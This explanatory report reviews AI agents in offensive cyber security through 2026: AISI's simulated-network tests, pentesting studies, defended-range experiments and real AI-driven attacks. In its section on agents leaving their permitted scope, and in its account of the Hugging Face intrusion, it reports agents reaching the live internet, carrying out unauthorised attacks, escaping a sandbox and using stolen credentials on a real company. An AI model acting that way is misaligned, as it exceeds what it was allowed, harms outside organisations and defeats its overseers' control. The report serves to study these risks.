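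In *Beyond Automation*, published in November 2026, Yu, Zhang and colleagues tested what such an operator adds. They matched 40 people with penetration-testing experience into 20 pairs and gave one member of each pair Claude Code, running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to examine an identical simulated company network, with an outer zone facing the internet and three internal networks behind it. The researchers also ran the same AI once on its own.

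| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of valid findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Obtained findings inside the internal networks | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Tested systems outside the permitted range | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |

The AI working alone scored higher than the average participant who used AI. But it kept finding flaws in the outer zone and never got further, while most participants with AI did. One participant gave up on an application where progress had stalled and sent the AI to another, where it got in, while the AI working alone kept exploring the first. When the AI reported that it had run out of options, another participant told it to keep looking and reached the internal networks. A third accepted a similar report and stopped.

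These examples show skill making a difference, but one run is weak evidence of what the AI can do alone. A stronger model might also have got further, since two models have now solved AISI's hardest simulated network. Every participant had some experience, so the study cannot show how a novice would have done. A person working without AI got the highest score, 158.

People still had to do a lot of checking. Expert reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by people with AI. Yu and colleagues' totals imply a rejection rate of about 19% for people without AI, so AI had a modest effect on accuracy. It had a much larger effect on volume, as reviewers had to examine 411 findings instead of 139. In a survey of 167 people with testing experience, mostly in China, about three-quarters of those who used AI said they checked its output substantially before relying on it.

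People with AI made 505 attempts to test systems outside the permitted range, compared with 8 by people without AI. A professional who does this may break the law or damage a stranger's system, so keeping the agent within bounds is a large part of the skill the job requires. Criminals do not need that skill because they can ignore the limits.

AI seems to have lowered the skill needed to break into a weakly protected system much more than the skill needed to get deep into a complicated one. *AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery Is Reshaping National Cyber Defence*, a guest commentary published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that something similar happened with the automated hacking tools of the 2000s. Those tools became standard for both attackers and defenders, and experts were then valued for what they could do beyond them. But the older tools could not choose their own next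 step, which limits the comparison. How much human expertise still adds will depend on how quickly AI agents learn to make the choices that the participants in Yu and colleagues' study made for them.

### The case for active defenders

Sperisen and colleagues argue that capture-the-flag tasks are becoming too easy to measure the best models. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted-access model from Anthropic, succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Once models solve nearly everything in a test, it can no longer be used to compare them or measure their improvement. Sperisen and colleagues expect the same to happen with larger simulated networks if nobody defends them. They want tests in which people detect the attack and respond.

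Using a live network did not make Lin and colleagues' test fully realistic, because the university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have stopped. Both the agents and the professionals could therefore act conspicuously with little risk of being stopped. In an exercise AISI described in July 2026, it used AI agents to look for weaknesses in its own cloud systems, and its monitoring flagged repeated attempts to take on other login identities. A real intruder who set off such an alarm might lose access before finding anything useful.

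Tests of attack alone also leave out what AI does for defenders. *Evaluating Agentic Cybersecurity in Attack/Defense CTFs* (Balassone and colleagues, 2025) reported on contests in which AI agents attacked and defended at the same time. The defending agents patched 54.3% of the vulnerabilities, and the attacking agents got in 28.3% of the time. The defenders' lead disappeared when their defences had to meet the operational constraints that apply in practice. Which side appears to be ahead can therefore depend on what the organisers count as a successful defence.

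Such tests are harder to build and to interpret. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that they cost much more and that the outcome depends on the defenders' skill. If an agent fails against one team and succeeds against another, the difference may be due entirely to the teams. Researchers would need to run each model against several teams or use a standard automated defence. An automated defence would make the results easier to compare but would leave out the human judgement that real intruders face.

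## The UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attacks

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents practise attack and defence. It is harder for an agent than a capture-the-flag task because the agent has to work through many machines and use what it learns on one to reach the next. Britain's AISI has built several ranges and used them to test models released between August 2024 and November 2026. The earliest models barely started an attack, while the latest finished one on a network that its builders had tried to secure. None of the ranges described here had human defenders.

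### The two original ranges

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models and describes AISI's first two ranges. The Last Ones simulates a corporate network that takes 32 steps to attack, from gathering information to controlling the whole network. Cooling Tower simulates a 7-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. AISI says experts arranged the machines and vulnerabilities in both ranges into a sequence.

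The researchers scored each agent by the average number of steps it completed over repeated runs. This measures partial progress, which a pass-or-fail score would miss. However, the steps differ a lot in size. The best run in the comparison completed 22 of the 32 steps, but AISI estimated that these would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, so more than half of the work remained. On those figures, the first 22 steps average about 16 minutes of expert time each and the last 10 about 48 minutes.

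Progress also depends on the token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may read and write during one attempt. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. Each tenfold increase added a similar number of steps, and AISI saw no levelling off. An operator needs money but no technical skill to let an agent run for longer.

### From 1.7 steps to a complete attack

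With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 9.8. Cooling Tower was harder. The newest models in the comparison averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of its 7 steps, and none got past three.

Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6 on the same budget. Opus 4.6 had gained about 6 steps from a tenfold increase in tokens, so it would probably have needed another tenfold increase, to about a billion tokens, to match Mythos Preview's average.

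Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower in April. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that come before the industrial equipment, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack that equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, gives results for a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first model to finish Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10. Both versions are called Mythos Preview, so anyone relying on the April results would have underestimated the newer one.

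Published figures for these tests do not always agree. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's model finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, as AISI first announced. In a May post, AISI gave the figure as 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI's estimate of how long the attack would take a human also varies, from 14 hours in the comparison of seven models to 20 hours in April. The choice of estimate affects only how impressive a completion looks.

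With so few attempts, chance can also produce large differences. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap as large as the one between 3 and 6 completions would occur more than a third of the time. The later version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real.

According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks these abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomous work. If so, a developer that only wants a better programming agent will tend to make it better at cyber attacks too.

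### Compounding errors and recovery

Suppose the 32 steps of The Last Ones were independent and equally difficult, and that a single failure ended the attempt. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step would finish the attack about 3% of the time (0.9³²). To finish 60% of the time, as the newer version of Mythos Preview did, it would need about a 98.4% chance of completing each step.

In this model, small gains in reliability per step greatly raise the completion rate. The 30% completion rate that Mythos Preview achieved in April corresponds to a success rate of about 96.3% per step. Doubling it to 60% requires cutting the error rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6%, an improvement that might barely show up in a test of single steps.

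In this model, every error ends the attack, but in practice an agent can often read an error message, work out what went wrong and try again. If the agent with a 90% success rate gets two independent tries at each step, its success rate per step rises to 99%, and it will finish the whole attack about 72% of the time. With three tries, it will finish about 97% of the time. Retries use tokens, which probably helps explain why larger token budgets bring more progress.

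A second try is rarely independent of the first, though, because an agent that has misunderstood a problem will often fail again in the same way. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to put those tasks in sequence or fix errors caused by their own actions.

The steps also differ in difficulty. Mythos Preview completed about 220 steps in its ten April attempts, including 96 in its three full completions, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps. They would have averaged only about 12 if every step had a 96.3% chance of success and the model could not recover from a failed step. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the result fits AISI's estimate that the later steps take an expert much longer.

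### Time horizons and the limits of short tasks

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that a model can complete at a stated success rate. AISI calculates it from short, self-contained tasks because two ranges are too few for the calculation. Experts completed over a third of these tasks while being timed, and AISI uses expert estimates for the rest. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

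An independent estimate, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, follows a method that the research non-profit METR uses for software tasks. For each model, it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(b·ln t − a))

Here t is the expert's time, a is higher for more capable models, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model has a 50% chance of success where ln t = a/b. Its 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon by a factor of 4^(1/b), so two studies can report very different horizons for the same model by choosing different success rates. Researchers then plot the horizons of successive models against time and work out how quickly the horizons double.

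In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for the period since late 2024 was 4.7 months. The first rate means nearly threefold growth in a year, and the second nearly sixfold. Other estimates are similar to the later one, at about 5 months in the independent study and 4.2 months for METR's software tasks by AISI's calculation. AISI's figure stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The trend therefore does not depend on one model or one set of tasks, although the studies share much of their method and may share its errors.

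Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell by how much. Only six of its tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six in every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. When a model succeeds at nearly everything, its fitted success rate hardly falls as tasks get longer, so nobody can tell at what task length it would drop to 80%. The true horizon could be a little over 12 hours or many times that.

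AISI keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, success rates are too high to calculate a horizon. Recent models also benefit more from extra tokens than older ones did. AISI later found that raising such limits changes how fast the best models appear to improve, as well as how capable they look. The 4.7-month figure therefore applies to progress at a fixed and fairly low limit, and an attacker willing to use more tokens might have seen faster progress.

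### Zero Energy

In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a network that its designers had tried to make secure. It simulates the IT systems of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted attack route.

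AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved Zero Energy without human help in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, never solved it.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed runs that solved the range | None | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |
| Median time per solution | – | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
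| Median cost per solution | – | $429 | $168 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long and cost more than three times as much, but headlines featured the five-hour figure. Some coverage also compared the five hours with AISI's five months of work, which, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, compares attacking a network with building one. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 74%.

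AISI also reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments to test them and built their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its ranges before. The design of the test may have encouraged this, because the network had no planted weakness to recognise and the agents had no internet access to download tools they lacked. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same network, so the newer models' greater ability must explain much of the result. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

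A setup error gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The agents had no login details, but Thesis9 reports that AISI considers their starting position equivalent to an attacker's existing foothold in the network. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether agents can break into a network from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

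AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". This is a fair description of the models' abilities, since a different setup or a larger budget might have produced better results, but it is less fair as a forecast of success against a real company. Zero Energy was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the agents fewer ways in but also less to search. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should not expect the same results.

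AISI says the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber security. OpenAI gives this rating to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also gives the rating to a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal. AISI's test mainly concerns the second ability.

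How well the test supports the rating depends on what counts as hardened. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities in a range of targets, but could not successfully attack fully hardened ones. AISI's and Irregular's findings may both be right, because they tested different targets and have no common scale for how well protected those targets were.

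Irregular's results also suggest why short tasks are a poor substitute for a range. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra had close average scores on Irregular's individual network attack challenges, at 94% and 100%, but only GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy.

### Defended and undefended targets

On AISI's first two ranges, the attack begins after the intruder has got into the network. AISI says these ranges also lack active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding. An agent could therefore try as many noisy approaches as its time and budget allowed.

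This makes recovery from errors much easier than it would be on a monitored network. On an undefended network, the agent with a 90% chance of completing each of 32 steps will always finish eventually if it can retry as often as it likes. With the same capability, it will finish about 49% of the time if each failed try has a 20% chance of alerting someone who shuts it out, and only about 18% of the time if that chance is 50%.

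Agents have also improved less at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the score on Irregular's evasion challenges rose from 51% to 52%, while the average score on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 85% to 100%. Better models may therefore gain less against a defender who is watching for attacks than their results on undefended ranges suggest.

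*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives a more direct comparison by testing AI attackers on several simulated networks, first without defenders and then with AI agents defending them. The attackers' success rates ranged from 41% to 100% without defenders and from 0% to 55% with them.

The benefit varied considerably between networks. Opus 4.6 contained the attack on a simulated military network in 48 minutes, and the attackers compromised none of the 15 machines. On a company network, the same model tripled the time the attackers needed and reduced the number of compromised machines by 45%, but did not keep the attackers out. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* identifies monitoring as the critical factor, which makes sense because a defending agent can respond only to activity the network records. The defending agents also made the same kinds of security mistakes as human teams.

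On one set of networks, the best defensive strategies kept every flag from the attackers for as little as $1.31 per session. However, protecting a flag does not prove that a company could have kept working in the meantime. In the earlier contests between attacking and defending agents, the defenders lost their lead once they had to meet practical operating constraints.

These experiments are from April 2026, before the Astra models existed. They show that an active defence can greatly change the result, but not whether it would stop the models that solved Zero Energy. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Results from those ranges would address this question better than another success on an undefended network.

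### The evidence behind the "major step change"

The NCSC's December post about a "major step change" responded to Zero Energy. The post's main new evidence is therefore a single test of three models from one company. The test network had no security team, and the models' safeguards were switched off.

That is good evidence that the models have become more capable, since no publicly released model had finished the much easier Last Ones before April. It is weaker evidence about the danger to any particular organisation. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC warned against reading the results as proof that AI can "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", but thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, especially those that do not meet recognised security standards.

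This judgement goes beyond what AISI tested, but it is reasonable. Many real networks probably have weaker controls than Zero Energy, and an attacker can choose which to target. But real networks are usually larger, and some have staff who would notice an intruder.

The NCSC expects that such attacks would probably be detectable, but detection helps only if someone responds in time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, so an attack of that length could start at 5:30 pm and finish just before 9 am the next day.

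According to Martin, the NCSC attributed the "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks reported in November largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. In those incidents, attackers used widely available AI on poorly protected targets, whereas Zero Energy shows what stronger models can do in a laboratory. Neither is evidence that criminals are already doing the kind of original research that AISI saw in its test.

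The NCSC told organisations to disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet, to patch the rest within hours, and to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. This advice would be sensible even if the test overstated the threat. The point about risk assessments follows fairly directly from AISI's results, because an assessment written in 2025 would describe models that could not finish even The Last Ones.

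### Agents that left their permitted scope

AISI's range scores measure whether an agent can reach its goal, but an operator who leaves it unsupervised also needs to know whether it will stay within its limits. According to AISI, agents left their permitted scope and acted on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35. The other five models stayed within scope in all 44 of their runs.

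These proportions are not a reliable estimate of how often agents misbehave. Most of the activity came from one sustained effort, and some later agents used material that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. The conditions were also unusual, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. OpenAI stressed that it does not ordinarily release its models in such configurations.

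In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. In others, the agent went outside its scope even though it had everything it needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet in this way, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave safely needed such an instruction.

AISI found no evidence of real-world harm and stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert. But the alert came from general security monitoring, after some of the activity had already happened. In the most serious case, a person outside the institute refused the agent's request. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance.

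Other organisations had similar problems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests that summer, mostly using basic methods. More capable models may not be easier to keep within limits. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

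Instructions alone are therefore a weak safeguard for an unsupervised agent. An operator may not think of every action to forbid, and an agent trying to finish a difficult task may find one that nobody considered. Restrictions built into the network do not depend on the agent's judgement. AISI has taken this approach in its own ranges by tightening control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent while it is running. It is also checking more carefully that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

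However, tighter restrictions make a test less realistic. AISI originally allowed internet access because a capable human attacker would have it. The agents on Zero Energy worked without internet access, although a real attacker's agent would have it.

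## Attacks by AI agents in 2026

The attacks that became public in 2026 generally used weaker models than those that solved Zero Energy, and many of the targets had weaker defences. The agents broke into organisations with little hands-on help from people, who still chose the targets and decided what to do with the stolen data. The clearest case of an intrusion without human direction began as a test rather than a planned attack.

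### Four operations compared

In September 2026, Anthropic described a series of cyber operations that it had disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of them, AI carried out or coordinated the attack itself instead of just giving advice. The company picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common such attacks are. None of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos.

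| Attackers | Targets | What people did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian espionage group | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe | Chose each target and refined the automated workflows | Took mail from at least eight organisations, over 300,000 national identity records and a drone maker's software |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Developed the system, used its findings and did some of the break-ins by hand | Took students' data from an education company and citizens' records from a government agency, and reached a retailer's live systems |
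| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations | Gave the agents their tasks and published the stolen data | Got into at least 14 organisations, including some that held data on political donors and party members |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | No total published | Set general goals and demanded ransoms | Took data from about 200 customers of one software company, among many others |

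The hacktivist, who attacked political parties, media and think tanks, had about twice as many targets as the espionage group. This is weak evidence of their relative abilities, because spies usually want particular secrets, in this case about Ukraine and military drones, and so have less reason to attack everyone they can. Anthropic's count for the espionage group also includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans.

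The success rates are hard to compare for similar reasons. The hacktivist got into at least a third of the 42 organisations targeted, a much higher rate than the "handful" out of about 30 in the 2025 espionage campaign. But Anthropic does not say how well protected the 42 were, and at least four of the break-ins used the same flaw. An attacker who finds a common flaw can succeed more often without being better at attacking organisations that do not have it.

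### Where people stepped back

The operators in the 2025 campaign approved each move from gathering information to breaking in. Some attackers in 2026 removed that approval step. A Russian-speaking criminal actor, which Anthropic calls GTG-50020, ran unsupervised agents that looked for weaknesses in live systems and tried to exploit them in the same process. Since not every attack needs this approval, the pause in 2025 was at least partly a choice by the operators or a result of how their models behaved.

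Attackers also automated some of the checking. In another of GTG-50020's processes, the system retested claimed access before reporting it. The hacktivist had agents vet findings from different AI models. This checking addresses the false reports that slowed the spies in 2025. Anthropic gives no error rates for these checks, so it is unclear how much human checking they replaced.

The human role varied as much between tasks as between groups. The Russian spies made every targeting decision themselves, but scheduled jobs collected data from some victims' cloud storage with no human involvement. When security products began to recognise the group's malware, its agents revised it automatically. The Chinese-speaking group had 13 agents collecting published material on a schedule, and its research into new vulnerabilities continued while its members were away. The members worked hands-on only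 against victims in China, although their agents also looked for targets abroad.

Anthropic found that people had kept the decisions that mattered most to them: choosing targets, making money from the results and reviewing what the agents had taken. The share of the work that AI did is a poor guide to how much damage an operation caused. Anthropic warns that autonomy and harm are "separate axes", and in several of the most serious break-ins in its report, a person directed every step.

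### How skilled the attackers were

RAND's researchers had expected novices with agents to start exploiting poorly maintained systems almost immediately. Anthropic goes further, concluding that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its cases support a weaker claim. One of the two Chinese undergraduates had worked as an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive cyber operations at another. That is more experience than a novice has, but much less than one would expect of a state espionage team.

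The hacktivist's skill is harder to judge. This one person had a custom scanner, a working exploit for a previously undocumented flaw and a searchable database with tens of millions of rows. A few years ago, an investigator could have inferred from these that the attacker was a strong programmer or had help from one. Claude helped build the exploit and much of the rest, so an investigator can now infer little about skill from them.

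The ShinyHunters affiliates provide the best evidence that AI replaced specialist knowledge. They often gave an agent a general goal, such as retrieving data, and left it to work out how the victim's systems were organised. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood those systems at all. But the affiliates belonged to an established criminal business and already knew how to pick victims and extort them. AI seems to have supplied the technical knowledge of each new network.

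### What 832 banned accounts add

The study of banned accounts by Guru and colleagues covers many more attackers in less detail, and most of them used AI in a more limited way. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop attack tools and other capabilities, but only 54 (6.5%) used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Anthropic's September cases, in which agents worked through every stage, are therefore unusual. Part of the difference may be due to change over time, since the study ended in March 2026 and the September cases are more recent on average.

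The rise from 33% to 56% in accounts posing medium or higher risk is based on a score from 0 to 100 that adds together the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible impact. Guru and colleagues added these instead of multiplying them so that an account could still score points if one was missing. Somebody who built working malware but never used it can therefore have a substantial score. The researchers say the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise does not measure successful attacks.

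The trend also depends on which accounts had enough detail to be included. People who use agents for long operations probably leave more detail than people who ask a few questions, and better monitoring may have recorded more of it in the second half of the year. If higher-risk accounts became about two and a half times as likely to enter the sample, relative to low-risk ones, that alone would produce the rise from 33% to 56%. A change that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the increase.

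Guru and colleagues point to a shift in attackers' requests, more of which implied that they were already inside a network. This makes a real change more likely, but the evidence comes from the same selected accounts, so it is not independent confirmation.

The study offers some support for Anthropic's claim that skill has become a poor signal. The researchers' assessment of each attacker's technical sophistication correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score. But they had to judge this largely from the attacker's activity, so the measure was rough, and a rough measure of skill would show a weak correlation even if skill mattered a lot.

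Guru and colleagues also found that using more techniques did not always mean a higher risk score. The group behind the 2025 campaign received the maximum score of 100 but used only 30 of the techniques in the researchers' catalogue, fewer than several low-risk accounts. The researchers attribute the group's score to the framework that linked those techniques into a continuous operation.

### The autumn wave

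On 22 September 2026, Martin reported that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon (2026) of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had begun to rise in September. Faisal (2026) reported in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* that, according to the agency, some of the attacks caused downtime, while others gave the intruder a foothold that an agent or a person could use later.

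The NCSC found that the exploited weaknesses were all familiar and, as Martin reported, described the activity as noisy and therefore easy to detect. It said that ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all of it. Anthropic, by contrast, found two sets of attackers using AI to discover previously unknown flaws. The two accounts cover different incidents, and the NCSC was describing only what it had seen. Investigators are more likely to notice a noisy attack through a familiar weakness than a quiet one through an unknown flaw, so quiet attacks through unknown flaws may be more common than the NCSC's sample suggests.

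Many of the attacks involved ARTEX, a freely available AI tool for penetration testing. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) reports that attackers adopted it within weeks of its release in July. ARTEX was removed from the code-hosting site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies continued to spread. Between June and late November, 8,427 ARTEX control panels were found on the public internet, 90% of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the count measures how widely the tool spread, not how many people used it in attacks.

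The Hacker News also reports figures that two security companies published for particular campaigns. Microsoft found that a group aligned with the Chinese state had used ARTEX agents to try to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations' cloud systems. In several cases, the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting the organisation. CrowdStrike described an October campaign in which another group based in China targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries. The group planted malware at nine of them, or less than 5%, though it may have gained some access to others.

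On 5 December, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) described ARTEX as one example of a wider shift to "largely automated cyberattacks". The bureau said campaigns since at least October had targeted organisations around the world, including government and law enforcement. The FBI uses the term "super intelligence" because a Trump administration executive order requires it in place of "artificial intelligence", as Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) explains. The term does not mean that the attackers had machines of superhuman ability.

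The size of the wave is hard to judge from these warnings. The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said it had responded to "numerous" incidents at federal, state and local bodies and at operators of critical infrastructure, but did not distinguish attempted break-ins from successful ones.

The "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks may also overstate the rise in attacks overall. Some criminals who already attacked organisations by hand probably switched to ARTEX, which would increase the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. Investigators also became better at recognising ARTEX after agencies published descriptions of it. Neither effect is likely to explain the whole increase, given how many organisations a single group could now try to attack.

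### Whether any intrusion ran without a person

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in part of its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the intrusion as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". The agent reached a limited set of internal datasets and several login credentials. The company found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models or datasets, but was still assessing whether it had reached customers' data.

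The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an attack by an OpenAI model that was taking part in a cyber security test. The model broke out of its sandbox, exploited a previously unknown vulnerability and used stolen credentials to run code on Hugging Face's systems. The alliance, an industry body, says no human directed the attack and calls it the first publicly documented autonomous AI attack.

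The Hugging Face case fits that description much better than the 2025 espionage campaign, which Dotterrer and colleagues had described in similar terms. People had set up the test and given the model a task, but they had not chosen the company as a target. In that respect the model had more independence than any attacker would normally want to give it. It also broke into a real technology company that had its own security staff and monitoring.

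One such event does not show how reliably an agent could break into an attacker's chosen target. Nobody has published how many similar runs failed to breach any system, and an agent that may attack any convenient system has an easier job than one that must get into a particular company. The company also detected and responded to the intrusion, so the case does not show that the agent could keep its access for long. It does show that current models can complete an intrusion outside a laboratory and without human help.

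The evidence on deliberate attacks is less definite. In the most autonomous attacks Anthropic describes, agents targeted several victims at once for hours or days with "minimal human input or supervision". In one data theft by a ShinyHunters affiliate, agents did "nearly all of the work" and took login tokens covering more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. The Hacker News reports that people still chose the targets and oversaw the agents in the autumn campaigns documented so far.

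Whether these attacks count as fully automated depends on whether the term refers to a single intrusion or the whole campaign. Suppose a criminal gives an agent a list of 50 companies in the evening and finds stolen data from three of them in the morning. The agent carried out the three intrusions without human involvement, but the campaign was not fully automated because a person chose the companies and will decide what to do with the data. Some individual intrusions in 2026 were probably fully automated, though Anthropic does not quite say so. There is no public evidence of a criminal or state campaign in which AI also chose the victims and profited from the results.

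### Forecasts compared with events

In its 2025 assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks to be unlikely. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "unlikely" means a probability of roughly 25 to 35%, so a single such attack would not show that the judgement was unreasonable.

The Hugging Face intrusion fits most of the NCSC's description, because it was automated from end to end and its use of a previously unknown vulnerability arguably makes it advanced. But the NCSC was assessing the threat from hostile actors, and no hostile actor was behind the intrusion. On the public evidence up to December 2026, the NCSC's judgement had held as a forecast of what criminals and states would do, but it was wrong by July if read as a limit on what AI models would be able to do.

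In the same assessment, the NCSC was much more confident in predicting that AI would "almost certainly" (a probability of about 95% or more) make parts of cyber intrusions "more effective and efficient", and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. The autumn wave bears out the prediction about frequency, at least for AI-assisted attacks, and the three-hour intrusions show the gain in efficiency. The evidence that attacks became more effective is weaker.

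In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would fundamentally transform cyber operations and that the timeline was "not years, it is months", as Martin reported. The rise that the NCSC identified began about three months later, which is consistent with that timeline. However, the alliance did not say what would count as a transformation, so the warning could fit anything from a modest increase in attacks to a collapse of existing defences.

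The NCSC's newer forecasts run to 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's assessment that attackers will likely use AI by then to exploit known weaknesses in old technology at scale. Attackers were already using AI to exploit known weaknesses at scale in the autumn of 2026, but it is uncertain how far this will extend to the ageing systems that run factories, utilities and public services, which their owners often cannot patch quickly.

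Forecasts about critical infrastructure are harder to judge because their wording varies. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reported a warning about AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028. Martin quoted the agency as calling a forecast about AI-powered malware "highly likely", which means a probability of 80 to 90%. The headline of the NCSC's *Cyber chief* announcement states, without giving a probability, that Britain is facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

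If the NCSC's forecast is read loosely, such attacks had already begun elsewhere, since the FBI counts government and law enforcement among the critical infrastructure sectors that attackers have targeted with AI since October. The forecast could instead mean only attacks that stop an essential service, such as electricity or hospital care. Preparing for the theft of a ministry's email is very different from preparing for the shutdown of a power station, so the forecast is of limited use to a planner who does not know which kind of attack the NCSC means.

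### Speed, scale and the harm they cause

The events of 2026 give considerable support to the view that AI has made attackers more efficient without making them more effective. The NCSC found that AI tools gave attackers no new capabilities. CISA observed attackers using the same methods against the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more organisations at once. Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely new technique, and in some of its worst cases a person directed every step.

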